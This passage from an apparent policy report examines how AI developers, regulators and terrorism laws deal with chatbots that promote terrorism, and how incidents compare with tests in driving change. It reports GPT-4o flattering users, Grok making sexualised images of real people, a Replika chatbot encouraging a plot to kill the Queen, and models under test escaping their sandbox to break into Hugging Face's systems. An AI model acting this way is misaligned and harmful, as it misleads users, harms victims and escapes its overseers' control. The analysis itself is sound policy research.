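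OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. The model's willingness to help matters only at the next stage, when the group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Testing ability first works for biological weapons, since a model that can't help with them needs no special safeguards. It would be of little use for terrorism promotion, where willingness matters more than ability.

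Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover AI that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The other two cover AI in a position to carry out disastrous sabotage and AI that automates research. For each, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

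This promise is weaker than the original. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to commit to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic still promises to delay under its current policy, but this applies when it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one.

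OpenAI's policy also lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic argues that if only the careful companies stop, the least careful ones set the pace. This reasoning would weaken almost any threshold for terrorism promotion, because anyone can already download a model that writes propaganda.

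The July 2026 policy has no threshold for hacking, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview over its hacking ability three months earlier. A company can act on a dangerous result without having set a threshold, but if it doesn't act, outsiders can't hold it to an earlier promise.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's rules

In the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. Fortune (2025) reports that the company said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. A bad enough result on persuasion could therefore have blocked a release.

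OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that the risk didn't fit the framework's criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its specification for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to Fortune, the change was part of a wider revision that divided safety experts. Some welcomed the clearer categories. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risks.

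Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "New" means that nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI didn't explain which of these criteria persuasion fails.

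Terrorist recruitment most clearly fails the severity test, because very few attacks other than those of 11 September 2001 would qualify. It is debatable whether the harm is new. Extremists recruited people long before chatbots existed, but they couldn't hold thousands of individual conversations at almost no cost. Radicalisation tends to be gradual, so other people may have time to intervene, though nobody can undo the deaths if they fail.

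OpenAI dropped its persuasion category shortly before FAR.AI told it about the results of the persuasion tests described earlier, so it no longer had a threshold for them. Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, but the release of Gemini 3 Pro showed that its threshold does not cover a model's willingness to argue for violence.

In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back into its rules by publishing the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document that explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI had decided a year earlier that persuasion didn't belong in its main safety policy, and the EU's code of practice requires companies to assess the risk of manipulation. The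 law is therefore the most likely reason OpenAI brought persuasion back, and no test result seems to have been involved.

The severity threshold is also much lower in the legal document OpenAI wrote for regulators. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the document covers models that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An attack as deadly as the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, which killed 51 people, would just exceed that threshold but fall far below the one in the Preparedness Framework.

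### Extremism in system cards

Companies test for extremism, and some mention it when they release a model. According to Heath, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 includes extremism as a category in a benchmark of forbidden content. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a scenario for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The card for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

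A benchmark category is more useful to outsiders than a red-teaming scenario because it produces a score they can compare across models. Red-teaming can uncover faults that fixed questions would miss, but if a card only names the scenario, readers learn little more than that someone tested it. The cards also don't define extremism, so readers can't tell whether it means recruitment appeals, hateful jokes, help with an attack or a mixture, and a score could improve because the company changed the mixture.

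No extremism score reported in a system card triggers a threshold. OpenAI's framework attaches safeguards and delays to its three tracked categories, and extremism isn't one of them. Anthropic leaves harms outside its four thresholds to other measures, including its usage policy. All three companies' usage policies forbid using their products for terrorism, but those policies bind customers, so a company can close the account of someone who asks for propaganda and still release another model that produces it.

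Most of the big developers or their parent companies also belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that helps members share information about terrorist material. Its main tool is a database of digital fingerprints of known terrorist images, videos and documents. Heath points out that the database was built to detect copies of existing content. It doesn't record which requests get a model to produce something new, so other companies don't automatically learn of one company's bad test result.

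### The EU code and California's SB 53

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, according to the text quoted by METR. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. A bad result can therefore bar a company from going ahead, but the company itself makes that judgment.

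Under the code, tiers must refer to a model's capabilities and may also refer to its propensities. A company could therefore base a tier partly on how often its model agrees to produce dangerous persuasion, which FAR.AI's test measures. Google's threshold for manipulation does not include this.

The code specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Promoting terrorism could count as harmful manipulation, which the code describes as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. An automated recruitment campaign aimed at millions might fit that description, but a chatbot that encourages one teenager probably wouldn't, even if the teenager later killed someone. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public security, so a company could add terrorism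 to its own list.

Heath considers the EU's AI Office the only body of its kind with real power to enforce its rules, because it can demand access to models and companies can face significant fines. But the office doesn't govern terrorism as a specific risk. If a model wrote terrorist recruitment appeals on request, the office would first have to show that this fell under one of the code's broader headings.

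California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. If the framework requires certain safeguards after a bad result, releasing the model without them can break state law and lead to a fine of up to $1 million. This is a significant change, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces only embarrassment.

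Companies still write the commitments that the law holds them to. Anthropic describes its main safety policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate documents, and OpenAI has divided its rules similarly. A company might therefore break its best-known policy and still comply with the law. The law may also make companies more careful about what they promise, since breaking a bold commitment in a legally required framework can now lead to a fine.

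SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and how it happens. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot urged a man to kill and he carried out a mass shooting, the shooting would not meet this second condition, even if more than 50 people died.

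The definition also leaves out risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere. Google raised this objection when the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested its chatbot. The objection now has some legal force in California, though it remains weaker for terrorism promotion than for instructions.

### Federal action in the United States

The US government has focused on the same few dangers. Its agreements with the major developers on testing before release cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*, and the executive order of June 2026 deals with hacking. The article says that officials appear to have no plan to systematically measure how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Britain's AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse, which is a little closer,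 but Heath notes that it doesn't name terrorism either.

Congress has considered the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which was still a proposal in August 2026. As Heath describes the bill, it would require the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Department of Homeland Security, to send Congress an assessment of terrorist uses of AI every year for six years. It would not require developers to run tests, publish results or fix anything.

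August Pfluger, who chairs the House subcommittee on counterterrorism, made a similar request in March. In a letter published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), he asked the GAO to study how AI has changed what terrorists can do and how federal agencies work with technology companies to limit it. This request was separate from the one that led to the GAO's undercover test of four chatbots. Both the study and the bill would give officials better information, which might eventually support a stricter law, but neither would require models to pass tests of terrorism promotion.

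The United States and EU countries can restrict exports of technology that could strengthen terrorists. Heath found no public case of a government restricting an AI model for this reason, though the United States used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their cyber safeguards were bypassed.

### Laws on terrorist content

Countries had extensive laws on terrorist speech before chatbots became common. These laws address the promotion of terrorism much more directly than the AI laws do, but hardly any of them require action in response to a test result.

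| Rule | What it does | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| UK offences of encouraging terrorism | Punishes the publisher | Published content |
| UK Online Safety Act | Makes services assess the risk of terrorist content and remove it | Content on the service; a test can inform the risk assessment |
| EU one-hour rule | Makes hosting services remove terrorist content | An official order about published content |
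| Australian transparency notices | Makes companies answer questions about terrorist content | The regulator's decision; neither a test nor a publication is needed |
| US First Amendment | Stops the government from banning most speech short of incitement | Neither; it limits what laws can require |

Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that the public is likely to understand as encouraging terrorism, if the publisher intends that effect or is reckless about it. This includes indirect encouragement, such as glorifying an attack in a way that invites people to copy it. But the offence requires a publisher with a state of mind, which a chatbot doesn't have, and an audience wider than one user. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, raised this problem in 2024 after a chatbot posing as an Islamic State leader tried to recruit him.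 He pointed out that only humans can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to say who would be responsible for the chatbot's words.

A user who posts a chatbot's propaganda can still commit the offence. A prosecutor might also argue that a company was reckless if it ignored a test showing that its model wrote propaganda. But the prosecutor would have to show that the company, not the user, had published the statement.

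The Online Safety Act was written for social media and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces it, said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another on the service, or if it searches several websites. A chatbot that only talks privately to one person could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

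This is the content law most likely to give a test result some legal force. Services covered by the Act must assess how likely their users are to encounter illegal material, including terrorist content, and take proportionate steps to reduce the risk. A provider that knew its chatbot wrote recruitment appeals could hardly claim in its assessment that the risk was low. But the Act doesn't specify how often a chatbot may fail a test, so Ofcom would have to decide.

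The EU's one-hour rule is far more precise but narrower. Since June 2022, services that host users' material have had to remove terrorist content within an hour of a national authority's order. Each order covers a particular item, such as a video or post, so the authority has nothing to order removed when a tester talks privately with a chatbot. If a model's propaganda does spread online, platforms must remove it when ordered, but the developer can keep selling the model unchanged.

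Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can send companies notices requiring them to explain how they deal with terrorist material. In March 2024 it sent notices to six companies, including Google. Google replied that over about eleven months it had received 258 user complaints about suspected terrorist or extremist material made with Gemini. The complaints were unverified, so they don't show how often Gemini produced such material. A company must answer or risk a fine, but an answer that reveals a problem doesn't oblige it to change the model. Like New York's hiring law, the notices force disclosure and leave the response to public pressure.

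In the United States, the Constitution protects much of the speech that Britain punishes. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A general essay praising an attack usually doesn't meet that test. The law is stricter about designated foreign terrorist groups. In 2010 the court upheld a ban on helping them, which applies even to speech if it is coordinated with the group.

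Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does. Companies are free to make their models refuse anything, since the First Amendment restricts only the government. But a federal law requiring models to refuse to praise terrorism would probably face a serious court challenge, more so than a law about instructions for making a weapon. This gives American lawmakers a reason to regulate help with planning attacks before promotion of terrorism, even if they consider both equally dangerous.

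### Legal limits on testing

Some laws apply to the testers themselves. Laws against child abuse images often make no exception for safety research, so a tester who asks an image generator for such material commits a crime if the safeguards fail. This legal risk is one reason the Stanford audit of the LAION datasets relied on outside child-protection organisations to confirm its findings.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to solve this problem. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. Without this authorisation, developers have mostly had to wait until abusive material appeared online to be sure that a model would make it, whereas authorised testers could find the fault before release.

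There is no equivalent scheme for testing on terrorism, but testers need one less. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect information likely to be useful to someone preparing an attack, but people with a reasonable excuse have a defence. Since 2019 the law has stated that this can include journalism and academic research. Tech Against Terrorism, which is based in Britain, has published two rounds of results. However, a court decides whether an excuse is reasonable only after someone has been charged, which may discourage a student or a small charity more than a large company with lawyers.

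These laws affect which harms get tested. Anyone can run a bias audit because it creates nothing illegal. Someone testing for attack planning has to store dangerous answers securely and may be unable to publish them. Hardly anyone outside the authorities could lawfully run the most direct test for child abuse images. Outside tests are therefore easiest to run where the harm is least severe, which makes it harder to compare companies' responses across domains.

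Developers can also face legal action over how they run a test. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July incident in which models it was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit accuses the company of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance. If it succeeds, developers will have a strong reason to isolate their tests better. They could also run fewer realistic tests, although a company that skipped a test and then released a dangerous model might face a worse lawsuit.

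### Whether terrorism should have its own threshold

Heath argues that developers and governments should assess terrorism as a risk in its own right. Terrorists could use AI for weapons, hacking and propaganda, and a company can stay below the limit in each category without anyone considering the total risk. He recommends regular red-teaming by specialists, a system for sharing intelligence about misuse, and permanent staff working on terrorism at government AI institutes. Heath has some interest in this, since he runs a start-up that works on evaluations and does red-teaming for OpenAI and Anthropic. His proposals would improve knowledge of the problem, but none would require a company to hold back a model.

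Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, also call for safety work and regulation that better match how extremists use AI in practice. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, and reports that the group has used leading AI models to improve its weapons, tactics and security. None of these uses caused a catastrophe by itself, but Juelich worries that small improvements add up and that a threshold set at thousands of deaths would miss them all.

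A company can argue, however, that a safety policy should concentrate on the worst outcomes. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention. If companies added terrorism as a category, they would face similar demands over fraud, suicide and child abuse, each of which may harm more people in a typical year. All three companies already have thresholds for the most destructive forms of terrorism, those using biological or chemical weapons.

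Some experts also doubt that the danger is large enough. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight. Companies could cite this as a reason to leave terrorism to ordinary content rules. But Heath and Juelich worry about these same lower barriers, so the disagreement is mainly over whether a gradual increase in ordinary attacks deserves the same treatment as a small chance of a pandemic.

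Stricter safeguards would also block legitimate speech. A GIFCT working group with members from industry, government and civil society examined safeguards against terrorist use of AI. GIFCT (2025) lists over-moderation and the misclassification of free speech among the weaknesses of content filtering, and warns against stigmatising communities. Governments disagree about which groups are terrorists, and some call peaceful opponents terrorists. A company that promised to halt a release over terrorism promotion would have to choose a definition of terrorism, and any definition broad enough to satisfy every government would cover ordinary dissent.

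Attack-planning help and terrorism promotion need different rules, though much of this argument treats terrorism as one subject. A capability threshold could work for attack planning. Companies already define biological thresholds by how much a model adds to what a novice or an expert could do, and they could do the same for attacks with conventional weapons. Anthropic already has some of the necessary tests. According to Juelich, Anthropic's researchers tested models on conventional weapons and military targeting, and found that on some tasks the models could do what only scarce, highly trained experts had done before. Anthropic's safety policy attaches no threshold to that result.

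A capability threshold makes little sense for promotion, because all the leading models would have crossed it years ago. A company could instead set a maximum failure rate, promising not to release a model that agrees to write terrorist propaganda more than, say, once in a hundred requests. If a model refuses all n requests in a test, the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

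(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A hundred refusals in a row would therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is probably below 1% would take about 300 consecutive refusals, and below 0.1% about 3,000. Generating 3,000 replies would cost less than $30 at the price of the published run of FAR.AI's test. These figures hold only if the test requests resemble those of real propagandists, who can rephrase a request until it works. The company would therefore need to keep some requests secret, change them regularly and test in several languages.

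The company would also need to set a limit on refusals of legitimate requests, since a model that refuses every mention of terrorism would pass the first test. With both limits, the company could commit to a level of caution before it knew the results, and outsiders could check whether it kept that commitment. Under SB 53, the commitment would probably remain voluntary, because terrorism promotion falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. For an open-weight model, the limits would cover only the version the developer published.

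## Whether real incidents bring more change than tests

A limit on failure rates would commit a company before any harm occurred. But many of the changes AI companies made in 2025 and 2026 came only after people had died, regulators had stepped in or a product had embarrassed its maker. Companies and governments may therefore respond mainly to victims, lawsuits and scandal, and only a little to evaluations. One way to check is to put dates on what a company knew beforehand, what happened and what it then changed.

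### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. The attack was a school shooting with no known terrorist motive, but it is the best-documented case of an AI company having a warning about a killer before an attack.

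OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company banned it. Two weeks after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had considered telling the police but had not found credible and imminent planning, the company's threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). Some employees had disagreed. Families of the victims allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the police and that the public relations and policy team overruled them, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). No court has yet tested that allegation.

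Staff were already arguing about the general threshold for reporting users. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a meeting in summer 2025 at which employees reviewed about ten cases to decide what the company should report. The investigators wanted far more referrals than the usual 15 to 30 a year. The legal team argued for users' privacy and warned that police can cause distress by arriving unannounced at a young person's home. In one case, a Texas teenager had role-played shooting up his school and uploaded a map of it. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since.

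That meeting was close to an evaluation of the company's own rule, since staff applied it to real cases and judged the results. The meeting may have had an effect. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago" and had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. These changes apparently came before the shooting, so the shooting can't have caused them. She added that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account. If the criteria were already in force by early February, reviewing old bans under them would have identified Van Rootselaar.

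OpenAI then responded quickly to public pressure. The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban about ten days after the shooting, and ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February. They left disappointed, and the justice minister threatened a new law, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Two days later O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, more local crisis support and better detection of banned users who come back. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

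OpenAI now refers many more users to law enforcement than it used to. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. The Wall Street Journal's earlier estimate was 15 to 30 referrals a year, or about four to eight a quarter. Two hundred a quarter is about 27 to 53 times that rate. Growth in the number of users or a different way of counting could explain part of the increase, but hardly all of it.

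It is much less clear whether the extra referrals prevent attacks. OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer whom police suspected of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag, and his lawyer denies his guilt. The other was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI has not published how many of the 200 led to charges or how many were harmless.

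Canadian authorities have changed less than OpenAI has. In late April the AI minister said he wanted to study OpenAI's information before regulating, and Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* reports that the country's AI Safety Institute was still negotiating what it would receive. The federal government had not decided whether its planned online harms bill would cover chatbots. In September British Columbia's attorney general was asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Some of the delay reflects a legitimate privacy objection. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and he saw little difference with a chatbot.

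The province's privacy commissioner has also tried to find out what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar and whether its answers could have influenced her. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the office first asked in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the material in September. OpenAI challenged the order in court. Without those records, outsiders can't tell whether the model behaved badly or whether the only failure was the decision not to call the police. A test of refusals would be relevant only to the first problem.

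### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

American states were meanwhile taking legal action over ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. Several sent OpenAI a subpoena in June 2026, as the company prepared to go public (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). Florida sued that month. Eight more states sued on 14 October (Wheatley, *Multiple states sue OpenAI, accusing it of harming children and deceiving parents*, 2026), seeking court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. Texas sued later in October, seeking restrictions and oversight as well as penalties (International Business Times UK, *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, 2026). OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry.

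On 30 October OpenAI announced new safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* lists the main ones. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they show no violent intent. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with anyone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. All users will get less detail about past mass attacks. According to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, this last restriction applies whatever the user's reason for asking, so it also affects historians and journalists.

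The Tumbler Ridge shooting, the states' eight lawsuits and at least two tests could each have contributed to OpenAI's new measures, and nobody outside the company can say how much. OpenAI announced the measures 16 days after the lawsuits, but it had been under pressure over Tumbler Ridge since February. It had also reviewed ChatGPT's answers from the undercover test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose report is dated 16 October. That same month, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test in which ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI's new measures include telling parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

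Damages from lawsuits make a company pay for more of the harm its model causes. A broad restriction that the company once thought would burden its customers too much can then become worthwhile, even if it has learned nothing new about the model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI reacted much faster to a less serious problem in 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

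OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results over their unease. Its written rules already discouraged sycophancy, but its release process included no test for it. The company also suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training that limited flattery.

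Tests therefore influenced this release for the worse, because they measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Researchers already had ways to measure sycophancy, including those in Ren and colleagues' 2024 comparison, so OpenAI could have caught the fault. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials went well.

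Platformer describes ChatGPT's sycophancy that April as pushing users into harmful delusions, and reports that OpenAI later changed both its rules for model behaviour and the model itself to deal with users in distress. But OpenAI withdrew the update before most of this harm was known. It acted quickly because everyone could see the fault and it could easily restore the earlier version.

### Grok's images of real people

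Warnings about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, came months before the scandal. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge tried Grok's new video tool and got topless footage of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. Consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate, and the campaign group The Midas Project warned that people would use the tool to undress others, but xAI kept the feature.

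In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) later estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Governments responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. The same day, Britain's technology secretary said the government would bring into force a law Parliament passed in 2025 that makes creating such images an offence. X had limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.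 The British plan to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act followed in February.

A retest showed that the fix was incomplete. Reporters at Reuters asked Grok to sexualise photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. With so few requests, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points, so the improvement could be chance. Rival chatbots refused the same kind of request, which strongly suggests that a fix was technically possible.

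The earlier tests had identified the fault, but regulators and governments gave xAI a much stronger reason to fix it. They acted because the victims were real, numerous and visible on a public website. Many countries also already banned some of these images, so officials could start an investigation without waiting for new laws.

### The count of attacks that involved AI

Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which an AI tool gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths.

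The Southport Inquiry, which the British government set up after the murder of three girls at a dance class in 2024, questioned OpenAI's Brian Fishman about some of the cases in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. They include the car bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, a stabbing by a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, that May, and an attack near Delhi's Red Fort that November. Fishman replied that ChatGPT would appear often because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. He has a point, since a count of incidents can't show which chatbot is more dangerous without the number of people using each one.

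The tracker has other limits. It relies on public cases, so it misses plots that nobody discovered and conversations that police or companies kept private. In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Hadley, the organisation's director, writes that arrests and prosecutions citing AI reflect conduct from months or years earlier. The category is also wider than terrorism. The tracker counts deaths linked to attacks in which AI helped, whether or not AI caused them. It would include an attack by someone who asked a chatbot for information he could have found in a search.

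*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) takes a sceptical view, and more than 30 cases do not refute it. To refute it, someone would have to judge what the attacker in each case could have done without the tool, much as an uplift study does with volunteers.

The dates in the list show that an incident is not enough to bring change. The Las Vegas bombing and the Pirkkala stabbing happened before OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and the company still applied a strict threshold to it. The only person killed in those two attacks was the Las Vegas bomber. At Tumbler Ridge eight people died, and the public also learned that OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar, the killer, without telling anyone.

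### Urgency and diagnosis

The three main cases give more support to the idea that incidents create urgency than to the idea that tests show what to fix. People often combine these ideas to reconcile the two explanations.

| Case | Warning beforehand | Start of the incident | First response | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Testers' unease, April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | New instructions, 27 April | Sycophancy tests before release |
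| Grok | Press test, August 2025 | Late December 2025 | Paying users only, 9 January 2026 | Block on sexualised edits of real people, 14 January |
| Tumbler Ridge | Ban and staff dispute, summer 2025 | 10 February 2026 | Written promises, 26 February | New limits in ChatGPT, 30 October |

In each case there had been a warning, but the company did much more once the public could see the harm. It did not respond faster when the harm was more serious. OpenAI reversed an update that made its model flatter users in days, but took more than eight months to announce its new limits on discussions of violence after eight people had died. The limits probably took longer because they required more work. The company could restore an old model overnight, but it had no earlier version of its referral process to go back to.

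The incidents also showed what to fix, without much help from tests. Users' screenshots were enough to identify GPT-4o's flattery, and the shooting exposed both the high threshold for referrals and the second account. OpenAI could have found the account problem with less harm by having employees try to return after a ban.

Tests were more useful for checking whether fixes worked. Grok still complied with most requests when Reuters retested it after X had announced a fix. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its new referral process in the same way, because OpenAI has published no error rates. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to any particular figures. An independent reviewer could give OpenAI's staff a set of past conversations, some from people who later became violent, and measure how many dangerous users and how many harmless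 ones they refer.

The release decisions described earlier are the main evidence that tests can bring change without an incident. OpenAI repaired GPT-5's weapons safeguards, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, before either model was known to have harmed anyone. Microsoft and IBM improved their face-analysis software after a published audit, without a death or lawsuit forcing them to. In these cases, as in the incidents, the company expected inaction to hurt it, whether through a catastrophe, lost customers or public embarrassment.

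Tests can also make a later incident more damaging for the developer. Tumbler Ridge became a scandal for OpenAI because the company had reviewed the account and decided against a referral. A developer that ignores a bad test result puts itself in a similar position if somebody is later hurt, since the families' lawyers can ask why it did nothing. Fishman faced questions about past attacks at a Southport Inquiry hearing, which also covered how rarely ChatGPT had refused Tech Against Terrorism's requests. This creates a risk that companies will test less so that they have less to explain.

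### Harms that leave no incident

Counting visible changes favours incidents, because a test that works removes the evidence of its own success. Suppose a developer's models have N serious faults, tests find a share t of them before release, and each fault that remains has a chance q of causing a public incident. Then the expected numbers are

incidents that occur = N(1 − t)q, incidents that tests prevented = Ntq.

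The ratio of prevented to visible incidents is t/(1 − t), whatever q is. If tests catch 80% of the faults, they prevent four incidents for every one that the public sees. Someone who read only news reports would see a few scandals followed by reforms and conclude that tests achieve nothing. All the visible incidents would come from faults that the tests had missed, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

The formula assumes that tests find dangerous and harmless faults equally often and that the developer fixes whatever they find. Neither assumption fully holds in practice, and nobody outside a company knows t. A developer that wants credit for its testing can therefore claim to have prevented any number of disasters, and nobody can check the claim. OpenAI's referrals have the same problem. No attack followed, which could mean that police stopped a killer among the 200 people referred or that none of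 them would ever have hurt anybody.

The bias is strongest for the most serious and rarest harms. No known attacker has used a chatbot to cause a pandemic, and waiting for one to do so would be unacceptable, so tests are the only evidence a company has about whether its biological safeguards are worthwhile. By contrast, the public complains about biased output and factual errors every day.

Terrorism promotion poses a different difficulty because its incidents may go unrecognised. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker counts practical help with attacks, so it would omit someone whom a chatbot had only persuaded. One of the few clear cases of encouragement is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a Replika companion chatbot about his plan, and it responded with encouragement. The court knew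 this because police recovered the messages. If a propagandist uses a model to write appeals and posts them under another name, readers have no way of knowing that a model wrote them, and no family will sue its developer.
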